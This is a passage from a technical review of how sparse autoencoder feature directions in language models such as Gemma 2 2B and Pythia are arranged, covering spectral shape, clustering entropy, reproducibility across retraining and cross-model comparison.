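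They then removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. The circle survived in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the time of year affecting many other words too, which leaves the seasonal pattern in the rest of the table. This suggests that two feature directions can be close because the features fire alongside the same other features, even if the two rarely fire together. A pairwise measure such as phi would miss this indirect connection.

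*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the same reasoning from calendar words to other symmetries, including one in music. In Bach's chorales, how often two chords appear together changes little when both are shifted to another key or inverted. This symmetry accounts for 82% of the co-occurrence structure, and the paper uses the symmetry to derive the arrangement of the chord embeddings.

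None of this work tested the directions of sparse autoencoder features in a language model. Still, it makes separate lobes for code, dialogue and scientific prose unsurprising, because few differences between kinds of text affect the co-occurrence of more words than the differences between these three.

### Similar outputs and useful quantities

Bricken and colleagues proposed that features lie close together partly because they have similar effects on the output. In their example, features that fire on full stops in different contexts should all make a space and a capital letter more likely, so they would naturally produce similar neuron activations. This explanation fits their one-layer model particularly well, because the neurons they studied feed directly into the output. But in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, later layers can process similar directions differently.

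Features that fire in similar contexts usually precede similar words, so it is hard to tell whether their positions reflect correlated firing or similar effects on the output. The most useful test cases would be features that fire in the same passages but promote different next words, such as one for opening quotation marks and one for closing them. These should lie close together if shared passages determine position, and further apart if effects on the output matter more.

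Some geometry doesn't depend on co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to state the relative position of pairs of American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The city vectors still formed a map, which predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network answered 98% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 93% when the researchers kept only the part of the vectors that encoded coordinates, and 22% when they removed it. The map exists because the task requires coordinates, so a model can place two concepts together for reasons other than similar statistics.

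### Mixing inside the autoencoder

Part of the clumping may also come from the dictionary. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an autoencoder with too few features mixes correlated concepts into the features it has. In their simplest experiment, a single feature had to represent two concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the feature learned only one of them. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the feature's direction also included some of the second, about a quarter as much. When the concepts tended not to occur together, the direction included the second with a negative sign. This hedging gets worse in narrower dictionaries, unlike absorption, which gets worse in wider ones.

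In an experiment on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, researchers added 64 new features to trained dictionaries, continued training, and measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones. The movement was greatest in dictionaries of up to 4,096 features, but it stayed above the level expected from random directions even at 65,536 features.

Allowing too few active features has a similar effect, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong*. They generated artificial data from 50 concepts whose directions were all at right angles, with 11 concepts present on average. A dictionary limited to five active features learned mixtures of correlated concepts and had a reconstruction error of 2.73. The correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so training favours the mixtures. The average absolute cosine between features was lowest when the limit matched the average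 number of concepts present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used dictionaries allow too few active features.

This mixing matters for lobes because it would make features that fire together point in similar directions even if the model stored every concept at a right angle to the others. If two features each absorb 0.3 parts of a third concept that often accompanies them, their cosine rises from 0 to about 0.08, four times the typical size for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Another Gemma Scope dictionary for the same layer could be used to test this. It also has about 16,000 features, but 176 are active per token instead of 41. If mixing produces much of the link between firing together and pointing in similar directions, the lobes should be harder to predict from the directions in that dictionary.

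## The overall shape of the set of features

Li and colleagues asked whether the decoder directions in a whole dictionary spread evenly over all the dimensions of the space. In Gemma 2 2B, the directions vary more along some axes than others, and this imbalance is greatest in the middle layers.

### Widths along successive axes

Principal component analysis orders its axes by how much the points vary along them, with each axis at right angles to the rest. For $n$ decoder directions with average $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$, these axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

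$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mathbf{d}_i-\bar{\mathbf{d}})(\mathbf{d}_i-\bar{\mathbf{d}})^\top .$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along axis $k$, and its square root measures the width of the set along that axis. For example, the four directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6) have eigenvalues of 0.64 and 0.36, so the widths are 0.8 and 0.6. If directions of length 1 average to nearly zero, as these do, their eigenvalues add up to about 1, so a large variance along one axis leaves less for the others.

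*Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) defines eigenvalues as following a power law if $\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$, which is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on logarithmic scales. Li and colleagues fitted such a line to the 100 largest eigenvalues in each layer. The slope was steeper at layer 12 (−0.47) than at layer 0 (−0.24) or layer 24 (−0.25). On the fitted line, the first eigenvalue is $100^{\alpha}$ times the hundredth, so the first axis has about 8.7 times the variance of the hundredth at layer 12 and about 3 times at layers 0 and 24.

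"The Geometry of Concepts" describes the set of features as a "fractal cucumber" because its width keeps falling from one axis to the next. The shape is less narrow than the name suggests. Even in layer 12, the set is only about three times as wide along its first axis as along its hundredth.

The feature directions in a dictionary don't seem to crowd into a narrow cone, which would be another kind of unevenness. *A Universal Vibe* (2026) reports that the average cosine between randomly chosen features was 0.0007 in one layer of a language model and 0.0014 in another. The average cosine is roughly the squared length of the average direction, so that length was below 0.04 in both layers, compared with 1 if all the features pointed the same way.

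### What random points would give

Li and colleagues' null model is a set of points from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same variance in every direction. A finite sample from it still has unequal eigenvalues. With 16,384 points in 2,304 dimensions, there are only about seven points per dimension, so some axes get more variance by chance, and principal component analysis picks those first. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of the eigenvalues, as a multiple of their mean:

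$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \le \lambda \le \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

Here $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.375, so the eigenvalues of a purely random set would run from about 0.39 to 1.89 times their mean. Its widest axis would have almost five times the variance of its narrowest.

Most of that difference lies outside the 100 largest eigenvalues, which are all close to the upper limit. Under the same law, the hundredth-largest eigenvalue would be about 1.7 times the mean.

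| Set of points | Slope over the 100 widest axes | Variance, first axis ÷ hundredth | Width, first axis ÷ hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | −0.24 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Layer 12 | −0.47 | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| Layer 24 | −0.25 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Isotropic random points | about −0.03 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

In all three layers, the eigenvalues are clearly less even than those of random points, but it is less certain that they follow a power law. A straight line on logarithmic scales fits many sequences well when the numbers are sorted from largest to smallest. The random points in the table would give an R² of almost 0.9, although their eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which is not a power law. A better test would compare the power law's fit with that of other curves over more than 100 axes.

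The unevenness slightly raises the cosines expected by chance. If layer 12's slope continued across all 2,304 axes, the typical cosine between two unrelated features would rise from 0.021 to about 0.028, and the typical cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour by chance would rise from 0.08 to about 0.11. A cosine of 0.3 would still be far above chance.

### Why an even spread is easy to rule out

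Clusters alone make the eigenvalues unequal. Suppose that 300 of the 16,384 features have cosines of 0.3 with each other and the rest are random. The direction that the 300 share would have about 13 times the average variance, far above the random limit of 1.89. A diffuse lobe has a similar effect. In the earlier example of code and English features with components of 0.05 and −0.05, the variance along the direction that separates them is nearly six times the average. Unequal eigenvalues therefore aren't necessarily evidence of structure beyond clusters and lobes.

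The activations are also uneven before any autoencoder processes them. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a language model's vectors often concentrate in a narrow cone, with high cosine similarities even between unrelated pieces of text. The suggested causes include word frequency and syntax, so people may be interpreting geometry as meaning when it mostly reflects these causes.

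*The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of variance along the first axis after subtracting the average activation. In text-generating models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, this share was highest in the middle layers. This pattern may not be universal, since preliminary experiments in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found a spike in the late layers instead.

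Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers may act as a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer axes. A simpler possibility is that the dictionary's shape follows that of the activations. Power laws also appear in the covariance of many neural systems, and often in the natural data those systems receive, as *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) notes.

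A covariance-matched null would test this. It uses random directions that favour the same axes as the real data, so that only structure beyond those preferences can stand out. There are two versions, which answer different questions:

- **Matching the activations.** Directions come from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance and are then rescaled to length 1. If their eigenvalues fall as steeply as the features' do, the dictionary's overall shape needs no further explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated directions this way as a starting point for training autoencoders.
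- **Matching the features.** Directions come from a Gaussian with the dictionary's own covariance. The eigenvalues then agree by construction, so this version tests for clusters or other structure that the covariance misses.

A reference model could also include a hierarchy. *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) derives the expected eigenvalues for data that combine many hidden factors whose variances follow a power law. If a measured spectrum differs from this prediction by more than random fluctuation, the data have structure beyond the hierarchy.

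### The comparison with raw activations

Li and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the model's activations fall much more slowly than those of the features. Taken at face value, this result would also rule out the first covariance-matched null, because the eigenvalues of random directions with the activations' covariance would fall too slowly.

A shallow slope is compatible with the dominant first axis that Razzhigaev and colleagues found, because a set of activations can have one very wide axis followed by many of similar width. The first axis is only one of the 100 points in the fit, so making its eigenvalue ten times larger would steepen the slope by only about 0.1.

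The larger problem is that decoder directions all have length 1, whereas activations vary in length, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they normalised the activations. Their plots include a scaled isotropic Gaussian spectrum for comparison, but scaling a whole spectrum only moves the curve up or down, whereas rescaling each activation to length 1 could change the curve's slope. If one token in 1,000 had an activation 100 times as long as the rest, and these long activations lay along one line, they would contribute ten times as much variance as all the other tokens together.

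A fairer comparison would rescale every activation to length 1, draw 16,384 random directions with the resulting covariance, and fit the slope the same way as for the features. If the features still had a steeper slope, feature splitting could be part of the reason. Each feature has equal weight in the dictionary's covariance, so a topic that the autoencoder has split into hundreds of features increases the variance along the directions those features use, even if the topic accounts for little of the activations' variance.

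### Other models and autoencoders

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the eigenvalue measurement on their own three dictionaries for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, which had about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features. The slopes ranged from −0.54 to −0.72, with R² around 0.92, and were slightly shallower for the larger dictionaries.

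These slopes look steeper than any that Li and colleagues found, but the two sets may not be comparable, because Peter and Søgaard describe a fit to the eigenvalues without mentioning a cutoff at 100. Over all 2,304 eigenvalues, isotropic random points would have a slope of about −0.33 for 16,384 features and −0.17 for 65,536. Random variation could therefore account for a good part of the steepness and much of its change with dictionary size.

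The eigenvalues describe axes rather than features and don't reflect how often each feature fires. They therefore don't support Peter and Søgaard's interpretation of the power law, that a small number of features capture most of the variance in the data. Even if the slope were −0.72 throughout, covering half of the variance among the directions would take about 270 axes. Peter and Søgaard also measured how strongly features fire, which is more relevant. The average squared activation fell with exponents of −1.03 to −1.27 in the middle of the range, and faster among the weakest features.

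A broader test uses leverage, which is high for features that point where the dictionary has few others:

$$h_i = \mathbf{d}_i^\top\Big(\sum_j \mathbf{d}_j\mathbf{d}_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\mathbf{d}_i$$

The leverages add up to $d$, so their average is $d/n$, and in a perfectly even dictionary every feature has that value. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses a ratio that is 1 when all leverages are equal and rises as they spread out. The 40 published weight matrices it tested, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, had ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. All 40 were less even than Gaussian random matrices of the same shape, whose ratios were at most 1.0005.

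The middle layers were the least even in all three groups of Qwen dictionaries. In Qwen3-8B, the ratio was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer. But in SmolLM2-135M, the most even dictionary was for layer 3, not the last layer, so the pattern Li and colleagues found in Gemma is not a general rule. Dictionaries trained on a copy of SmolLM2 with random weights had ratios of only 1.0038 to 1.0065, which suggests that most of the unevenness comes from what the model learned.

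Borobia and colleagues used only isotropic controls, but leverage also gives some evidence about covariance-matched ones. The inverse matrix in the formula compensates for the width of each axis, so a Gaussian cloud has nearly equal leverages even when it is elongated, as long as many axes contribute. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the leverages of a random cloud with a slope of −0.47 would vary by about 4% of their mean. The leverages in three real dictionaries for that model varied by 28%, 40% and 47%. Unequal widths of that size are therefore not enough to explain the result. Silent features might explain some of it, since they were left in the dictionaries and their directions affect the leverage of all the other features.

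### Clustering entropy

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how clustered the directions are beyond their overall shape. They used entropy, which is higher for more spread-out distributions. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The clustering entropy is the difference between that maximum and the entropy of the features:

$$H_{\text{gauss}} - H_{\text{features}}$$

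This is in effect a comparison with the second kind of covariance-matched null. A larger value should mean more clustering.

The published account of the result contradicts itself. It describes the features as strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, and presents this as consistent with the "reduced clustering entropy" there. But by the definition above, reduced clustering entropy means less clustering. The plot may show ordinary entropy mislabeled as clustering entropy, or the interpretation may have the sign reversed.

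The printed formula for the Gaussian also appears to contain a mistake. The correct entropy in $d$ dimensions is

$$H_{\text{gauss}} = \frac{d}{2}\big(1+\log 2\pi\big) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\lambda_i ,$$

but the paper omits the ½ before the sum. Doubling the width of a one-dimensional Gaussian multiplies its variance by 4 and should raise its entropy by log 2. The printed version raises it by log 4. It would be correct if $\lambda_i$ were the widths, but the paper defines them as eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

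If the calculation contains the same mistake, it would distort the comparison between layers, because the missing half depends on each layer's eigenvalues. If the fitted slopes apply to all axes, the error would raise layer 12's clustering entropy by about 30 nats relative to layer 0's. The revised preprint and the version that the journal *Entropy* published in March 2025 have the same slopes, formulas and contradictory description, so comparing them doesn't show whether the calculation contains the mistake.

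Estimating the features' own entropy is difficult even with the right formulas. Li and colleagues kept the 100 widest axes and used the distance $r_i$ from each feature to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

$$H_{\text{features}} = \log(n-1) - \Psi + d\,L, \qquad L = \text{the average of } \log(\theta + r_i) \text{ over all features}$$

Here $\Psi$ is a constant that depends on $k$. The paper doesn't define $\theta$, which is presumably a small number that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The standard estimator also includes the logarithm of the volume of a unit ball, which is about −91 in 100 dimensions. Leaving it out would shift the estimate for every layer by the same amount.

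The method assumes that the density of points is nearly constant within the distance $r_i$. This assumption fails badly in 100 dimensions. For 16,384 points from a Gaussian with variance 1 along every axis, a typical point is 10 units from the centre and about 10.8 units from its nearest neighbour. The ball that should cover a small, uniform neighbourhood therefore reaches past the centre of the whole set. Small errors in distance also matter because the formula multiplies the average logarithm by 100, so a 1% error in every distance changes the entropy by about 1.

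For this Gaussian, the true entropy is about 142, and the estimate, with the volume term included, would be about 15 too high. Subtracting the estimate from the exact value would give a clustering entropy of about −15 for points with no clusters, although true clustering entropy can't be negative. The error also depends on the shape of the set, so it may differ between layers. A better baseline would be the same estimator applied to 16,384 random points with each layer's covariance, since most of the error would then cancel.

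## Maps from retrained dictionaries, other layers and other models

Most of the maps, clusters and shapes described so far come from a single dictionary per layer. Training a dictionary starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. If a map shows how a language model organises concepts, its main structure should reappear when the dictionary is retrained, and perhaps also in a neighbouring layer or a similar model.

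Three things could return: the individual features, the groups they form, or the relations between groups. A map can fail on the first and still pass on the others. Suppose that the features in a family share a direction $\mathbf{u}$, and that each also has a part of its own at right angles to everything else:

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \sqrt{0.4}\,\mathbf{u} + \sqrt{0.6}\,\mathbf{e}_i$$

Suppose the features in a family share a direction $\mathbf{u}$, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.4. A second training run finds the same $\mathbf{u}$ but divides up the rest differently, so the remaining parts of its features are orthogonal to the old ones. Every old feature then has a cosine of 0.4 with every new one. Researchers usually require at least 0.7 to count two features as the same, so by that rule the second run recovers none of the old features. But the family has the same centre, and its members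 are as close together as before. If another family shares a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the same way, the cosine between members of the two families is $0.4\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ in both runs.

### Matching features within one model

Two dictionaries for the same layer describe the same activation space, so their decoder directions can be compared directly. The simplest matching rule pairs each feature in the first dictionary with the feature in the second that has the highest cosine, but several features can then share a match. One-to-one assignment allows each feature only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Suppose features A and B have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with X, and 0.3 and 0.6 with Y. The simple rule matches both to X. One-to-one assignment matches A to X and B to Y, because that pairing totals 1.5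 and the opposite pairing totals 1.1.

In practice, the two rules mostly agree. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the sets of features that each rule matched for GPT-2 and found an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets.

Features with similar decoder directions can still fire on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) worked with image models, removing a feature, then separately removing its match from another training run, and comparing the two changes in the model's output. The second change came close to the first for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the setting. Many of the failures are unsurprising, because one-to-one assignment gives every feature a match, even a poor one. But the cutoff that best predicted success was a decoder cosine of 0.96 combined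 with an encoder cosine of 0.71. If language models are similar, two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 will appear in the same part of a map but may not have the same effect on the model's output.

### How many features return

Early results were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs on GPT-2 as robust to the choice between two random seeds. In the GPT-2 dictionaries used for stitching, which were small by later standards, only 6% of features lacked a match in another dictionary of the same size.

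In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They matched the two dictionaries' features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

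They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia. About 35% of a typical dictionary's features had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had a 42% chance of returning in each run, independent of the other runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features therefore seem to return in nearly every run and others in almost none.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this directly with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features for layer 7 of GPT-2. They matched features by decoder cosine alone, with the same 0.7 threshold, and called a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. On average, a feature returned in about 75% of runs, well above the 42% for Pythia. However, the criterion was looser, and the dictionaries were half the size and were trained on the residual stream instead of a feedforward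 block.

The type of autoencoder also matters. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations for each token, unlike the original ReLU design. JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
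| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU dictionaries were more reproducible than TopK ones and that allowing more active features reduced the overlap. In the table, however, the ReLU dictionary reconstructs the activations least well.

Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, but later results are mixed. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the stable share fell from 56% to 48%. In Pythia-160M, it rose from 42% to 63% in layer 4 and fell from 51% to 32% in layer 7. Differences of a few points aren't reliable, because Gerasimov and colleagues report stable shares of 52% and 45% in two comparisons that appear to use the same GPT-2 settings.

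Still, for Gemma 2 2B, the model used for several of the maps in earlier sections, over half of the features on a map of 16,384 would probably reappear in almost every retraining run, and only about 1% would almost never reappear. These figures are for TopK dictionaries, whereas the published maps mostly use Gemma Scope.

### Higher consistency, and what it costs

*Position* reports a more optimistic result, an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features in TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features for layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Because this is an average cosine, it can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, and it came from the settings that gave the highest consistency in a sweep. The average was 0.51 for the features that fire least often and 0.96 for those that fire most often, so the parts of a map that cover common patterns should be the most reproducible.

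*Position* ranks TopK above ReLU, while the other two studies rank ReLU higher. Many features in its ReLU dictionaries almost never fired and matched poorly, which lowered the ReLU average. Not all studies count such features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, treats a feature as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1. Differences in how studies count features that rarely fire could explain at least part of the disagreement.

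The amount of training data matters more for features than for reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although 5 million tokens were enough for reconstructions nearly as good as the reference's. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that a retrained dictionary would give the same map. More training doesn't remove all the instability. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share of features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

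In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries for consistency, using a method that drops the encoder and searches for the best sparse combination of features separately for each activation. Across two language models and two image models, the average cosine between matched features was 0.84, about 18% higher than the average of six standard designs but only 2% higher than the best of them. Training took roughly ten times as long per token as it did for a ReLU or TopK dictionary.

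Their experiments also show how a consistency score can be misleading. One version of the method scored 0.84 on Pythia-160M, but 3,191 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates. After they added a penalty for similar features that fire together, the duplicates disappeared and the score fell to 0.81. The penalty also changes the map by pushing apart features that would otherwise be close neighbours. A dictionary can therefore be reproducible partly because its training objective determines the geometry.

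### What happens to the features that do not return

Unstable features are more often about spelling than stable ones are. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. Typical unstable features fire on "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones include features for the phrase "no longer" and for reflexive pronouns. The unstable features also fired less often, and removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

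Some features that fail to return are easy to interpret, though, so a sensible label doesn't tell a reader whether a dot would appear again on a map of a retrained dictionary. In one Pythia dictionary, Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on single characters inside longer words.

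The individual directions of unstable features change between runs, but the features stay in roughly the same part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of one run's unstable features captured almost as much of the variation among another run's unstable features as the other run's own axes did. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features by direction in one run, and it worked about equally well in other runs.

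A simulation shows how this can happen. The data came from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover the same plane about equally well. The features that tile a circle could vary between runs for the same reason.

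This is some evidence that groups can survive when features don't, but the shared region in GPT-2 is very large. The unstable features effectively occupy about 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. That region is far broader than a single cluster on a map. The result shows that retraining reshuffles directions within a broad region, but it doesn't show whether the base64 or cooking cluster would return.

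### Comparing two models

Cosines between decoder directions from two different models are meaningless. The vectors may have different numbers of entries, such as 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Even when the numbers match, the first axis of one model has no reason to correspond to the first axis of the other. Researchers therefore run the same text through both models and pair features whose activations are correlated. This requires both models to divide the text into the same tokens.

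Bricken and colleagues matched features between two one-layer models trained from different random seeds. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features therefore match across models better than neurons do, but similar activations do not show where a feature lies relative to the others.

Researchers can compare positions by using each model's own table of similarities. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) in the first model. The second model has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, so the directions are (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Each feature has a cosine of 0 with its counterpart, and the first model's third feature has a cosine of 1 with the second model's first feature, although they are unrelated. But the cosines between features within a model are the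 same in both models.

| Pair of features | First model | Second model | Second model, features 2 and 3 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is 1. If the matching step swaps features 2 and 3, the correlation falls to −1, so the comparison depends on matching the features correctly.

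Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used this approach, known as representational similarity analysis, on the distances between decoder directions. They also used SVCCA, a more flexible measure that reduces each set of directions to its main axes, finds weighted combinations of those axes that correlate across the two models, and averages the correlations. As a control, they repeated both measurements with features paired at random.

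| Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B against layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B | Matched features | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Correlation of distances | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

Both results are far above chance, but a rank correlation of 0.195 means the distances in one model account for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks of the distances in the other. Low values are expected when most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles, since the small differences among them may be mostly noise. SVCCA scores higher partly because it can stretch the space as well as rotate it. The two maps therefore share some broad axes, but most individual distances differ.

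The comparison also covers a minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or formatting, pairs with no top keyword in common, and cases where several features shared a match. This left 10% to 30% of the pairs in most comparisons. They note that removing the punctuation and formatting pairs raised the scores significantly. For the Gemma models, they calculated activation correlations from 22,500 tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in a thousand would fire only about 22 times.

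They also selected features that fire on words for emotions, countries or time, and shuffled the pairs within each topic. This control is stricter because a broad divide between topics can't produce a high score.

| Topic | Pythia-70M and 160M: matched | Shuffled | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B: matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
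| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

All of these SVCCA scores are clearly higher than those for shuffled pairs, except the score for countries in Gemma. A score that high would arise by chance about 7% of the time. These results are the best evidence that the arrangement within a topic carries over between models. But the models in each comparison belong to the same family and probably saw similar text. If correlations in the text shape the geometry, as Karkada and colleagues and others argue, similar text alone should give the two models similar geometry.

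Features that fire similarly may not be arranged similarly. Lan and colleagues mention sets of features with an average activation correlation of 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Middle layers matched best, and the first layer of each model matched nothing above chance.

### From layer to layer

All layers of a model share the residual stream, so directions in neighbouring layers are comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 dictionaries for each layer of GPT-2 and looked for features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to some feature in the next layer. Most features with such a match were stable, meaning that they recurred when the dictionary was retrained, and stable features became more common with depth. Stable features are thus also more likely to have a match in the next layer.

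Other methods follow features by what activates them. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) represents each feature by the 500 activations on which it fires most strongly, and matches features whose sets need to move the least to become each other. It compares layers as far apart as the first and last of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every dictionary in the collection started from the same random seed. They point out that this probably explains some of the success of an earlier study that matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Two dictionaries that start from the same directions and train on similar activations can learn similar features where dictionaries with independent starts would have learned different ones.

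The same caution applies to maps. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* describes UMAPs that look alike within blocks of layers: 1–3 and 4–6 in GPT-2, and 4–5, 11–14 and 19–22 in Gemma 2 2B. The team judged this by eye, and the maps showed only clustered features, which were a small minority in Gemma. The team found the resemblance striking because each autoencoder was trained separately, but the Gemma runs shared a seed, so they were less independent than separate training suggests. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations because each layer only adds its output to the residual stream.

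Yan and colleagues followed features for everyday concepts through all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their UMAP plots showed one dense mass in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle and a more connected arrangement near the end, while their ball mapper graphs showed several smaller clusters in the middle layers. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed at layer 0 and better separated at layer 25. Some neighbourhoods persisted throughout. For example, a search for "fox" kept returning features for Fox News, with "wolf" nearby. These are also visual impressions, and because the tool selects features by description, a change in the picture can reflect a change in which features it selected.

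### Testing a whole map

None of these studies measures whether the clusters in a language model's dictionary reappear after retraining, and there may be no published test of this. The closest is an experiment by Choi and colleagues on the image model CLIP. They clustered the decoder directions of one run with k-means, assigned the features of another run to the nearest cluster centre, and compared the cluster sizes. The rank correlation was 0.95 for their method and 0.22 for a nested dictionary. They also clustered each run separately and compared the centres. For their method, when clusters averaged 192 features, the centres agreed as well as those from repeated k-means runs on a single dictionary. When clusters averaged three features, they agreed 88% as well.

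Nested dictionaries did poorly in the same CLIP experiments, with an average cosine of just 0.27 between matched features. It is worth checking whether this also happens in language models before relying on nested dictionaries to draw maps at several scales.

A similar test for a language model could use the 96 existing GPT-2 dictionaries. It would cluster each dictionary separately, match the cluster centres between runs, and check whether matched clusters contain the same features or passages. Comparing the cosines between cluster centres across runs would test whether the relations between clusters recur. Reclustering one dictionary would give the highest score to expect, with sets of random directions as a baseline. Some runs should use different training text, because both of the main seed studies kept the training data fixed.

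The test must include features without a good match, because a comparison limited to well-matched features would pass almost automatically. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.6 in one run, and each has a cosine of 0.9 with its counterpart in another. If the differences are unrelated, the counterparts will have a cosine of about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.49, so they will still be close neighbours.

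## Controls with random directions and random models

A map could look the same after retraining without showing anything that the language model has learned, because every run uses similar text and the same training objective. To see how much the text and objective can produce on their own, researchers have trained autoencoders with random directions and others on language models with random weights. Most of these experiments measure how readable or useful the features are, not where they lie. They still matter for maps, because readable labels often make a map convincing.

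### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues, who released their preprint in February 2026 and later revised it, compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three restricted designs:

- The frozen decoder keeps its decoder directions at their random starting values. Training can still change the encoder, which controls when each feature fires.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more, an angle of at most 37 degrees.
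- The frozen encoder keeps its encoder vectors random. Training sets only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

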